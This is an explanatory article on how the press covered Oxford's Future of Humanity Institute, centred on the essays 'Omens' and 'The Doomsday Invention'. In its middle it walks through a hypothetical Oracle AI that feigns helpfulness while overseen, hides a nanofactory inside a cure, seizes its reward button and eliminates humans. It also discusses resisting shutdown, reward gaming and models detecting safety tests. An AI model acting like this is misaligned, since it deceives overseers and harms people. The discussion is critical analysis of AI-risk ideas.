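# The Future of Humanity Institute in the press: "Omens", "The Doomsday Invention" and later coverage

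## The institute, its ideas and its press before 2013

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until it closed in April 2024. Two long magazine features introduced it to general readers: Ross Andersen's "Omens" in the online magazine Aeon (February 2013) and Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention" in The New Yorker (November 2015). By then Bostrom's main worry was artificial intelligence (AI), but reporters who called the institute in its first seven years had mostly asked about other things, such as smart drugs or whether the universe is a computer simulation.

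### Founding, money and staff

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had become a futurist and philanthropist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Tom Ough repeats the staff's story that Bostrom won Martin over after the university seated them together at a donors' dinner, but he concedes that the details are hazy.

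The grant covered a few people for three years. In his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, counts three salaried researchers besides the director. They did not have to teach, and Bostrom told Ough that he wanted to give brilliant people as few distractions as possible. But they still had to apply for academic grants and write what the grants required. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, and Sandberg admits that a fair number may have served the funders more than the institute's own questions.

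Bostrom, a Swede, had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, and later physics and computational neuroscience. Sandberg, another Swede, knew him from the Extropians, an online community of the 1990s. Sandberg's speciality was whole brain emulation, which means copying a human mind into a computer. He is the more playful of the two, and once wrote a paper on what would happen if the Earth turned into blueberries. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, had pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members promise to give away a tenth of their income. He also helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey arrived in 2011 and 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. Robin Hanson,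 an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, was a research associate. He coined the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space, an idea that later mattered a good deal to Andersen.

### Existential risk, and the turn to AI

Several of these people had a background in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association (Writer Interviews, *Nick Bostrom*, 2008). FHI's first major project, which had European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement.

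His interest in catastrophe was just as old. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) warned that accelerating technology might be carrying humankind into a critical phase. A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Under the second half of this definition, humanity can survive an existential catastrophe. Examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a world that reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. This idea is closely linked to transhumanism, because if much better ways of living are possible, never reaching them is a loss on the same scale as extinction.

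Bostrom argues that technology is more worrying than asteroids or volcanoes. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so those hazards are unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred, and the evidence on asteroid impacts and eruptions supports this. Humans have no such record with technologies that haven't been built yet. He therefore puts most of the risk in advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and machine intelligence. He acknowledges in a footnote that a long run of survival is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody is left to observe a record that ended in extinction.

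The larger difficulty is that there are no statistics for a hazard with no track record. Bostrom reports that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and that the median answer in one informal poll, mostly of academics, was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. He says such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable estimate might be much higher or lower.

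His case for acting anyway rests on the number of future lives at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Bostrom also notes unsolved problems about very small chances and infinite values. Someone who rejects the moral assumptions may still want to prevent extinction, but cannot use this calculation to rank it above curing malaria. The same reasoning later contributed to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

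The institute's focus shifted gradually to AI. In Sandberg's account, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller. Around 2010 the institute began to wind down its enhancement work, because the likely effects looked minor compared with those of AI and global catastrophes. In January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI, where participants could read an early manuscript of the book and hear Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company. It held a second in December 2012.

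### Smart drugs and simulated worlds

Little of this reached the newspapers. The Future of Humanity Institute kept a list of its media appearances, and the entries before 2013 focus heavily on enhancement, life extension and Ord's giving. In 2010 the Daily Mail sought comment on teenagers who bought smart drugs online before exams. That December the BBC's story about Ord and Giving What We Can was the most popular of the day on its website. The list also includes existential risk and AI, such as a Swedish newspaper's 2011 inquiry about the future of machine intelligence, but these were two subjects among many.

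Profiles of Bostrom followed the same pattern. The headline of the Guardian's *The ideas interview* (Sutherland, 2006) presented him as a transhumanist wrestling with the ethics of human enhancement. Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Nick Bostrom* (2006) picked out a passage in which he named slowing or reversing ageing as the big prospect for healthy adults. Oxford Alumni Magazine (2009) opened by asking which enhancements were available, and Bostrom replied that he was fairly sceptical of the current smart drugs.

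The simulation argument made him famous. In its full form it concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before reaching technological maturity; almost all mature civilisations lose interest in running detailed simulations of their ancestors; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If mature civilisations run huge numbers of these simulations, simulated people far outnumber the originals. With a thousand simulated histories for each real one, all of equal population, 1,000 in every 1,001 people with experiences like ours would be simulated, and nobody could tell which kind they were.

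Tierney (2007), in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, described the simulation argument to readers of the New York Times. He explained the logic fairly, including the two alternatives to the conclusion that we live in a simulation, and quoted Bostrom's "gut feeling" that the chance we do is 20 per cent. Tierney thought the chance was higher, maybe above 50 per cent, and spent much of the column on jokes about the "Prime Designer" who might switch us off. He mentioned only in a parenthesis the possibility that civilisation destroys itself first, which was the subject of Bostrom's life's work.

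PopMatters' *Lead Us Not Into Speculation, Nor Excessive Computation* recounts that the European press had been covering the idea for a few years before Tierney's column, and that Keith Olbermann then took it up on the American news channel MSNBC. Shanks (2007), in *Is He for Real?*, remarked that the 20 per cent guess would have been cute from an eight-year-old. Hanson, in *Strangeness Heuristic*, noticed that people who blogged about the column were less sceptical than the 300 or more who commented on the newspaper's own blog. He suspected that the bloggers were deferring to the Times, while the commenters judged the idea by how strange it sounded.

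### The Atlantic interview of March 2012

*We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction* (2012), a question-and-answer interview on The Atlantic's website, was the first of these pieces to cover existential risk thoroughly. The interviewer, Ross Andersen, who wrote "Omens" a year later, let Bostrom explain the moral arithmetic and the argument from the track record at length, and pressed him on the difficult parts.

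One of these was the doomsday argument, according to which people underestimate the chance that humanity will end early. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, that 200 billion humans will ever live and that 200 trillion will. About 100 billion have lived so far. If each person is a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having any particular place in the birth order, such as the 100 billionth, is a thousand times greater with the smaller total. The probability of that total therefore rises from 50 per cent to about 99.9. Bostrom told Andersen that he was not at all sure the argument was valid.

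Bostrom was more confident in an argument that needs no mathematics, which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white or grey, but one day someone may draw a black one, a discovery that causes disaster, and there is no way to put it back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials. Bostrom said that if it had been possible to make one by baking sand in a microwave oven, civilisation would presumably have been doomed.

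AI has only a small part in the interview. When Andersen asked which technology worried him most, Bostrom began with biotechnology, because anyone could download the gene sequence of smallpox and machines that print DNA were improving. He named AI second, as a major risk "in the longer run", once it reached human and then superhuman ability. Later he mentioned the institute's work on the control problem, his name for the problem of making a superintelligent machine do what people want, but he did not explain why it might be hard. io9's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* reprinted only the first three answers, in which machine intelligence appears once, as a possible source of new weapons. It introduced Bostrom as famous for claiming that we all live in a simulation, though he had given that only a one-in-five chance of being true.

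When Andersen asked about films, Bostrom complained that Hollywood shows AI risk as an army of robots and a muscular hero with a machine gun, because a good story needs an evil enemy and a human victory. Eight months later, the British press portrayed the risk in a similar way.

### "Terminator studies" at Cambridge

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype. The announcement made a sober case for worrying about AI. It argued that since brains show that matter can think, even in a space the size of a skull, it would be rash to assume that computers never will. If computers came to write programs as well as people do, they could improve themselves, and this might lead to an "intelligence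 explosion" in which machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965. Price then compared humans with gorillas, which are dying out because people have reshaped their surroundings, not because people are hostile to them.

The headlines were more sensational. The BBC ran *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* above a still from The Terminator. In *Hasta la vista, humanity* (2012), Metro asked whether robots would wipe out mankind "like Terminators". The Sun reported that top scientists were taking up "Terminator studies", in a story Fox News carried as *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*. Tallinn had told Price that when he was feeling gloomy, an accident with AI seemed a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. The Register turned this into "You're more likely to die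 from robots than cancer".

In the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) on the forum LessWrong, a reader counted references to the Terminator films in 16 news stories about the centre. Eight carried a picture from the films and 11 mentioned them in the text. Only New Scientist's report, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), made no reference to killer robots from films. The proportions are rough, because the sample included only stories that forum members had happened to link to, while Google News listed 119 sources.

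*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, argued that editors like the contrast between old Cambridge and the wild threats studied there, and illustrate it with well-known films even when the researchers have said that the real danger is of a different kind. Reporters copy one another and then form their own idea of the subject from the resulting coverage. According to the post, this leads people to dismiss a whole subject because it looks like something silly. The coverage also had benefits. Rees told WNYC Studios that the generally positive response had amazed him, and granted that robots from the films made for a good story. In the LessWrong thread, FHI's project manager regretted an article in the Sunday Times but was glad that the term "existential risk" was getting out at all.

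A careful reader of the news could therefore have learned a fair amount by January 2013. The BBC had quoted Price, well below the Terminator picture, on "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us", which is close to the central problem. But neither the BBC piece nor Andersen's interview explained how a machine that people had built to serve them could come to have such interests. Neither piece mentioned Armstrong and Dewey, who were by then working full-time on AI safety in Oxford.

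## "Omens": Aeon's visit to the institute in 2013

Ross Andersen spent a week with Bostrom in Oxford in December 2012, shortly after the "Terminator studies" headlines. Aeon published his essay "Omens" on 25 February 2013. A short biography from about that time, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ross D. Andersen*, lists his main interests as cosmology, space exploration, nature and the philosophy of technology, and the essay covers all of them. About a third of it is on AI. That part explains how a machine that people had built to help them might end up destroying them, an explanation missing from both the Cambridge coverage and Andersen's own Atlantic interview.

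### From dinosaurs to human technology

The essay begins with a piece of thigh bone, weighing more than 20 pounds, that a friend gave the Oxford professor Robert Plot in 1676. Plot decided that it came from a giant human who had died in the biblical Flood. It was actually from a Megalosaurus, and it became the first dinosaur bone to appear in the scientific literature. Andersen saw a Megalosaurus skeleton at Oxford's natural history museum, where he had gone to meet Bostrom.

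Ninety-nine per cent of the species that have lived on Earth are extinct, including more than five tool-using hominids. Andersen explains that the planet is not becoming more dangerous, although the fossil record can give that impression. If you divide Earth's history into nine ages of 500 million years, mass extinctions appear only in the ninth. But life was single-celled for most of that history, and a mass extinction is visible only when many different kinds of fossil disappear at once.

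Andersen then sets aside the natural hazards, as Bostrom does. No nearby star looks likely to explode before the Sun swallows the Earth. Astronomers track asteroids, and Bostrom expects governments would make an enormous effort to deflect a large one. In the account Andersen follows, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano some 70,000 years ago reduced humanity to a few thousand breeding pairs, but people are now far more numerous and live almost everywhere. Bostrom wondered whether survivors of a collapse could rebuild after earlier generations had burned the easily accessible fuel. Even if it took them 100,000 years, he said, that would be "a brief pause on cosmic time scales".

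Andersen next considers nuclear weapons. There are too few to aim at every human being, so extinction would require a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. He doubts the soot would rise high enough, because the Kuwaiti oil fires burned for ten months and put little smoke into the stratosphere. That comparison is shaky, since a burning city can produce a much stronger updraught than a burning oil well. Andersen is more worried about engineered microbes, which small groups may one day be able to make. The cult that gassed the Tokyo subway had travelled to Africa in 1993 to look for Ebola.

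Bostrom was then writing a book about AI. Andersen says that Bostrom started it in early 2012, which is probably too late, since guests at the institute's 2011 conference could already read a draft.

### Dewey's Oracle AI

Most of the AI passage comes from a conversation over tea with Daniel Dewey. He had been a software engineer at Google who read AI papers at night. He sent Bostrom an unsolicited paper he had written about how to choose an intelligent machine's motives, and the institute hired him a year later.

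Andersen asked Dewey how we know that the human brain isn't the upper limit of intelligence. Dewey replied that brains are good at what people needed on the savannah and terrible at anything involving probability. He added that the ancient Greeks knew every fact they needed to discover natural selection, yet it took thousands of years for someone to put them together. Stuart Armstrong noted that the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is tiny, but there are 7 billion humans and chimpanzees are endangered. These are decent reasons to think that a smarter machine is possible and would matter a great deal. They are little help in predicting when anyone could build one, and Andersen guessed that the field might still be ten major insights away.

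Bostrom advised thinking of such a machine as a force of nature like a hurricane, strong but indifferent. A chess program can pursue its goal only on the chessboard, but a machine with a goal in the physical world could use anything in that world to achieve it. Dewey said that "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence", meaning that almost any goal, pursued far enough, uses up matter and energy that people need to live. The machine wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, just as builders don't have to hate the ants on a building site to kill them. Choosing a kinder goal may not help, because a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness might keep everyone on heroin.

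Nobody sensible would hand civilisation over to a machine like that. Someone might, however, think it safe to build an Oracle AI, a hypothetical AI that only answers questions. Dewey's example in "Omens" shows how this could go wrong:

1. Engineers build a machine that learns from reward. Whenever it solves an engineering problem, someone presses a button on its side. Its goal is to maximise the number of presses over the entire future.
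2. While people control the button, the best way to get presses is to be helpful. The machine answers well and adds safety features that nobody had thought of. It may even help to extend human lives. People use it more and tell it more about the world.
3. One day someone asks it to cure a rare disease. It supplies a design that looks like a treatment but is really a microscopic factory under its own control.
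4. It can now make whatever technology it wants. It converts much of the Earth into machinery that protects the button and presses it as fast as possible.
5. It deals with anything that might interrupt the presses later. Humans are near the top of the list, followed perhaps by asteroids and the eventual expansion of the Sun.

The second step is the most persuasive part of the argument. A machine whose only goal is to have the button pressed and a machine whose goal is to give good answers behave identically while people are in charge. People therefore can't tell from good behavior which one they have, and each success makes them trust it more. The story doesn't require malice or a malfunction. The engineers wanted correct answers but rewarded button presses, and the machine found a better way to get presses.

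The first step is more open to criticism than the third. It assumes that a machine trained with a button will come to value the presses themselves, without limit and for all time. If training instead produced a machine that liked solving engineering problems, or one that was satisfied with today's presses, that machine would have much less reason to seize anything. The third step is the easiest to mock, because it assumes that a machine could design working nanotechnology without running experiments and that nobody would check the design. But Dewey only needs some route to power, so a reader who dislikes this one can substitute another.

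Dewey thought the obvious response, which is to lock the machine up, restrict its answers and erase its memory after each question, would be very hard to get right. An oracle needs information about the world to be useful, and a machine that is very good at explaining things might use that information to work out what its keepers are hiding. He described the plan as building a powerful system "that is your enemy" and putting it in a cage. The word "enemy" is at odds with Bostrom's comparison to a hurricane, but that comparison is misleading too, because the machine in Dewey's example is indifferent to people but, unlike a hurricane, plans around them.

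### Why Bostrom hoped to find nothing on Mars

Over dinner the conversation turned to Curiosity, the rover NASA had recently sent to Mars to look for signs of past life. Andersen writes that it works "a bit like the Terminator", a film also mentioned in other coverage of the institute. Bostrom said he hoped the rover would find no such signs.

His reasoning starts from how large the human future could be. Small stars called red dwarfs may warm human habitats for hundreds of billions of years. Several people at the institute were modelling how far humanity could spread, and they agreed that self-copying probes could settle the Milky Way in less than a million years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so the probes would have to average about a tenth of the speed of light. Anders Sandberg thought humans might reach a third of the visible universe, about 100 billion galaxies,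 before the universe's expansion carried the rest out of range.

If this is feasible, somebody should have done it already. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky noticed the puzzle in the 1930s, and in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where are they?" Most planets in the galaxy are older than the Earth, yet telescopes show only dead matter. Over lunch in Washington, Robin Hanson told Andersen that something must stop planets from producing civilisations that colonise the galaxy. This obstacle is called the Great Filter. Life may hardly ever begin, or it may rarely get beyond single cells. Travel between stars may be harder than it looks. Advanced civilisations may prefer to stay at home, or they may destroy themselves.

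Bostrom cares more about when the filter comes than what it is, because humanity would already have passed an early filter but would still face a late one. Finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth would suggest that life starts easily, which would remove one of the best candidates for an early filter.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence could be. An early filter and a late one start out equally likely. If the filter is early because life almost never begins, the chance of independent life on Mars is 0.1 per cent. If the filter is late, the chance is 50 per cent. Finding life would then be 500 times more likely with a late filter, so the odds of a late filter would go from even to 500 to 1, and its probability from 50 to about 99.8 per cent. A perfect search that found nothing would be milder good news. That result would have a 99.9 per cent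 chance with an early filter and a 50 per cent chance with a late one, so the probability of an early filter would rise from 50 to about 67 per cent.

These figures assume that an early filter must be at the origin of life. Suppose it is equally likely to be at a later stage that our ancestors also passed, such as the evolution of complex animals. If the filter is at that stage, Martian microbes would have a 50 per cent chance even though it is behind us. Averaging the two possibilities gives microbes about a 25 per cent chance if the filter is early. Finding them would then only double the odds of a late filter, raising its probability to about 67 per cent. This is why Andersen says that a fossil vertebrate would be much worse news. It would mean that complex animals had evolved twice in one solar system, which would rule out their evolution as the filter too. The New Yorker's 2015 profile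 used the same Mars argument, and its first part is also headed "Omens".

A late filter needn't mean extinction, since starships could just be too difficult to build. AI is also an awkward candidate for the filter, a problem Andersen doesn't discuss. After getting rid of its makers, Dewey's machine would go on to protect its button from the death of the Sun, and might well spread across the galaxy to do so. If civilisations often ended like that, astronomers would still have to explain why they can't see the machines.

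### Ord's choice

On his last day, Andersen visited Toby Ord. Ord and his wife, Bernadette Young, hoped to give £1 million to charity over the course of his career. Ord said the best charities reduce suffering thousands of times more effectively than others. Andersen wanted to know whether someone that careful about doing good thought extinction was more pressing than poverty or disease.

Ord had been splitting his efforts between the two while he worked out which was more important, though he found it "increasingly plausible that existential risk is the biggest moral issue". Bostrom ranked reducing existential risk above every other humanitarian project, even the eradication of smallpox, which had saved 100 million lives. By his published arithmetic, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving that many people. Andersen calls this "a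 brutal calculus for the living", but he doesn't question the assumptions behind it. Aeon later published an essay against longtermism that questioned them.

### Who is missing

Ord's uncertainty is the nearest thing to a disagreement in the essay. The six researchers Andersen quotes are Bostrom, Dewey, Armstrong, Sandberg and Ord, who all worked at the institute, and Hanson, who was a research associate. None of them worked mainly on building AI systems, and none appears as a sceptic about the danger. In a long online debate in 2008, Hanson had argued against the idea that a single AI might suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world, but Andersen quotes him only on the filter.

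"Omens" takes superintelligence as its starting point and doesn't explain how a machine would reach it, which a sceptic might have questioned. The essay never describes an intelligence explosion, although the Cambridge announcement had explained the idea three months before.

An outside expert might also have given a better answer about the state of the field. Andersen asked about Geoffrey Hinton, whose team in Toronto had just made a breakthrough in deep learning, a method that trains many-layered networks of simple units. Dewey agreed that the work was important, but said that "the really impressive stuff" was hidden away in AI journals. His example was a program from the University of Alberta that had learned to play a maze version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules. Both turned out to matter, but Hinton's method led to today's chatbots.

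When Andersen asked Dewey whether AI was the most severe threat in the near term, Dewey said he wasn't sure and called the idea "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". A reader could easily miss this caution because it comes after several paragraphs about a machine that takes the planet apart.

### What readers took from it

Some people did miss it. io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid from space?* said these thinkers consider AI much deadlier than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. It also said they were preparing humanity for the intelligence explosion, which it described as the moment when AI surpasses humanity's ability to control the planet.

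Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct that never occurred to you* turned the essay into a list in order of increasing dread: nuclear weapons, biology, AI and the absence of any sign of alien life. It explained the button and heroin examples reasonably well, but attributed Dewey's words about the button to Bostrom. It also reported that Bostrom dismissed global warming, which he never mentions in the essay.

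The Oracle AI example made the strongest impression on the blogger Jason Kottke, who reprinted all of it in kottke.org's *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, called it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months" and recommended a video of yelling goats as an antidote. The Long Now Foundation's *How long is humanity's future* quoted the passages on risks from technology and on the trillions of people who might never live. The science writer Ed Yong (2013) included the essay among his 15 favourites of the year in *Top Science Longreads of 2013*, where he praised its beauty and quoted a passage about dinosaurs.

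In Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), Paul Gilster, who writes about interstellar travel, expressly left out the essay's AI section. He was struck by the research suggesting that fewer than 100 people had settled Polynesia, and imagined small bands leaving for other stars in the same way. He also saw the essay as an argument for a strong space programme, with colonies that could survive disasters on Earth, including "runaway artificial intelligence". Colonies seem doubtful protection against the AI in Dewey's example, which plans for the expansion of the Sun and so would probably also take a colony on Mars into account.

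The Future of Humanity Institute noted on its website that the essay had been "very popular". One enthusiast on LessWrong, in *[link] Well-written article on the future of humanity*, thought it was perhaps the best introduction to existential risk for a general audience, but this person already knew the subject and was guessing how newcomers would react.

Newcomers were often unconvinced. In MetaFilter's discussion *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* (2013), the first commenter called the AI part "a tired SF cliche masquerading as deep philosophical insight". Another objected that the essay skipped all the weaker systems that would come before an oracle and change people and society. A third, aged 51, pointed out how little energy a brain uses and doubted that a machine could match it without consuming far more. This commenter expected human-level AI to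 remain science fiction for the rest of their life.

### The AI passage in 2026

Andersen shared some of this caution. He wrote that AI's pioneers had embarrassed the field in the 1950s by promising that computers would soon prove new theorems and beat grandmasters at chess. A computer had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and AI systems have now proved new theorems too. An early sign was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that paired a language model with a program that checked its output. In December 2023 its developers reported in Nature that it had improved on the best answer then known to a case of the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid you can choose with no three in a line. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics.

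Real engineers have also rewarded something different from what they wanted, as Dewey's engineers did. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race. Exploiting a badly chosen reward inside a game is still very different from planning to seize the button.

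Dewey's worry that a confined machine would guess at its situation looks more ordinary now, because language models sometimes write during safety tests that they suspect they are being tested. A model's good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe when it has guessed this.

Today's systems still differ from the oracle in important ways. The engineers of Dewey's machine gave it a single goal that covers the entire future. Current models learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and rewards then shape their behaviour, so nobody writes a goal into them or can say exactly what goals they end up with. They have also learned that people don't want to spend their lives on heroin. Their developers connect them to the internet and let them write and run programs, rather than keeping them in a vault.

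## "The Doomsday Invention": The New Yorker's profile of 2015

When Andersen visited Oxford, Bostrom's book on AI was still a manuscript. It came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a New York Times bestseller, which is unusual for a dense work of philosophy. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promoted it on Twitter, writing that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it, and Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning about AI. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Musk, Hawking and the book had the media "buzzing".

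Academics were divided about the book. Brundage (2015) reviewed it favourably in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. But one Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and didn't want to criticise him publicly told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make a list of the top ten existential threats.

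In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark ran a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that works to reduce existential risk. The meeting brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI, and someone had advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a goal that people could support without expecting a catastrophe. Musk pledged $10 million for such research, and the Future of Humanity Institute helped assess the applications.

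Khatchadourian (2015) described these events in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom for The New Yorker. He also reported that Musk was about to give the institute $1.5 million for a policy unit, but did not say whether this money came out of the $10 million. The first of the profile's three parts, "Omens", covers Bostrom's life, existential risk and the Great Filter. "The Machines" gives a history of AI and summarizes the book's argument, and "Mission Control" moves from the institute's offices to a conference at the Royal Society in London. Unlike Andersen, Khatchadourian interviewed many people who build AI systems, including several who thought Bostrom was wrong.

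### Fourteen lamps and a blender

Bostrom grew up as an only child in Helsingborg, on the Swedish coast, and hated school. In 1989 he came across an anthology of German philosophy in a library, read it in a forest clearing and decided he had wasted his life so far. He finished his last year of school from home in ten weeks by taking special exams. As a graduate student in London he tried stand-up comedy to become a better communicator. He joined the Extropians' discussion group in 1996 and soon became a leading transhumanist.

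In the profile, Bostrom arrives at the office at two in the afternoon and drinks a lunch of blended vegetables, fruit and whey powder. He listens to audiobooks at two or three times normal speed, chews nicotine gum to help him think and avoids shaking hands. His office has fourteen lamps. At the Royal Society, Khatchadourian noticed a band around his ankle with contact details for Alcor, an Arizona company that will freeze his body when he dies in the hope that someone can revive him later.

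The profile's vivid portrait of Bostrom makes his argument easier to dismiss. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, says early in the profile that the debate about AI "is really about religion", and the biography that follows seems to support Lanier's view. A friend from graduate school traces Bostrom's interest in science to his "understandable desire to live forever", and a reader may conclude that his warnings of doom come from the same desire.

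Bostrom has hoped for a superintelligence since the 1990s, which gives some reason to distrust his judgement about how powerful one would be. Khatchadourian suspects as much when he writes that Bostrom often credits machines with "nearly divine abilities". But that hope also makes it hard to call Bostrom a technophobe. He told the Royal Society that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. His argument also doesn't depend on his personal habits, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, took the danger just as seriously.

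In *From The New Yorker*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, Conn (2015) recommended the profile for its extensive background on Bostrom, who sat on the institute's scientific advisory board.

### The case for worry

The profile explains the intelligence explosion, which Andersen's essay had left out, and traces the idea to I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good said that once people build a machine that can design better machines than they can, they need never invent anything else, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

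Bostrom told Khatchadourian that AI could also become superintelligent suddenly without an intelligence explosion. Researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot. The brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, so the step from one to the other may be easy. Progress could look slow and harmless until just before the machine is far ahead of everyone.

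The danger comes from what Bostrom calls instrumental goals, which are things worth having whatever else you want. More computing power and better technology would help a machine whose only goal is to win a game. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it couldn't win. A machine that could plan well enough might pursue all three goals without being told to, as Dewey's button machine did.

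Khatchadourian supports this with the example of Eurisko, a real program that learned a naval war game in 1981 by playing 10,000 matches against itself. It then entered a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them expendable, and crushed its human opponents, who insisted on changing the rules. The next year Eurisko won again by sinking its own damaged ships. The example shows that a program can find a way to win that its opponents never thought of and would find repugnant. It doesn't show a program gathering resources or resisting a shutdown, which is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

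The argument also assumes that the machine will keep its original goal however clever it becomes. Khatchadourian attributes this belief to Bostrom without giving a reason for it. *Superintelligence* explains that a machine has a reason to protect its current goal, because it would be less likely to achieve that goal if it switched to another. This reasoning applies only to a machine that has a definite goal.

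Bostrom's greatest fear is that solving the control problem may take longer than building the AI. His book opens with a story about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper and protector. They expect finding an egg to be so hard that they put off learning to tame an owl.

Much of *Superintelligence* is about possible ways to control AI, but in the profile Khatchadourian mostly just remarks that nobody has a coherent solution. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey don't appear. The only person in the profile who seems to be doing technical work on AI at the institute is a gaunt man at a whiteboard, who says irritably that his problem involves "planning". Khatchadourian also doesn't name Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for years, and refers to him only as the main founder of the Singularity Institute.

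### The sceptics, and a story about moonshine

Most of the sceptics thought Bostrom was worrying far too early. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said AI was "eons away". One leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", but in conversation he agreed that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten years, and that anyone who disagreed should show him the evidence.

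Researchers had raised a different doubt in 2009, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, organised by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Nobody knew whether intelligence could keep rising, whether a machine could get smarter by improving its software without slowly learning from experience, or whether a program could rewrite itself without breaking. But David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, refused to say he was 99 per cent sure that people were safe for fifty years.

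Russell answered the sceptics with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered how much energy atoms contain, called the idea of using it for power "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in annoyance and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the missing breakthroughs in AI might also "happen overnight". He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described weren't real.

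The story is a good answer to anyone who is certain that AI is eons away. But it is only one example, which Russell chose because the expert was wrong, and the history of AI has plenty of examples of the opposite mistake. In 1955, the founders of the field thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in a single summer. Even in Russell's example, people had some time to prepare, because Szilard's idea took 12 years to become a bomb and depended on the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938.

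The profile has a better example from AI itself. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a computer to describe what is in a picture would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the program only made automatic associations and didn't understand what it saw. He then admitted that human intelligence might work the same way, in which case he was wrong.

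Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon said the disagreement about timing depended on how the brain works. If the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks that evolution stumbled on, AI is very far away, but if it runs on about twenty-three general mechanisms, researchers might soon have them all. Mitchell was no longer sure that anything was missing.

### A sum that doesn't add up

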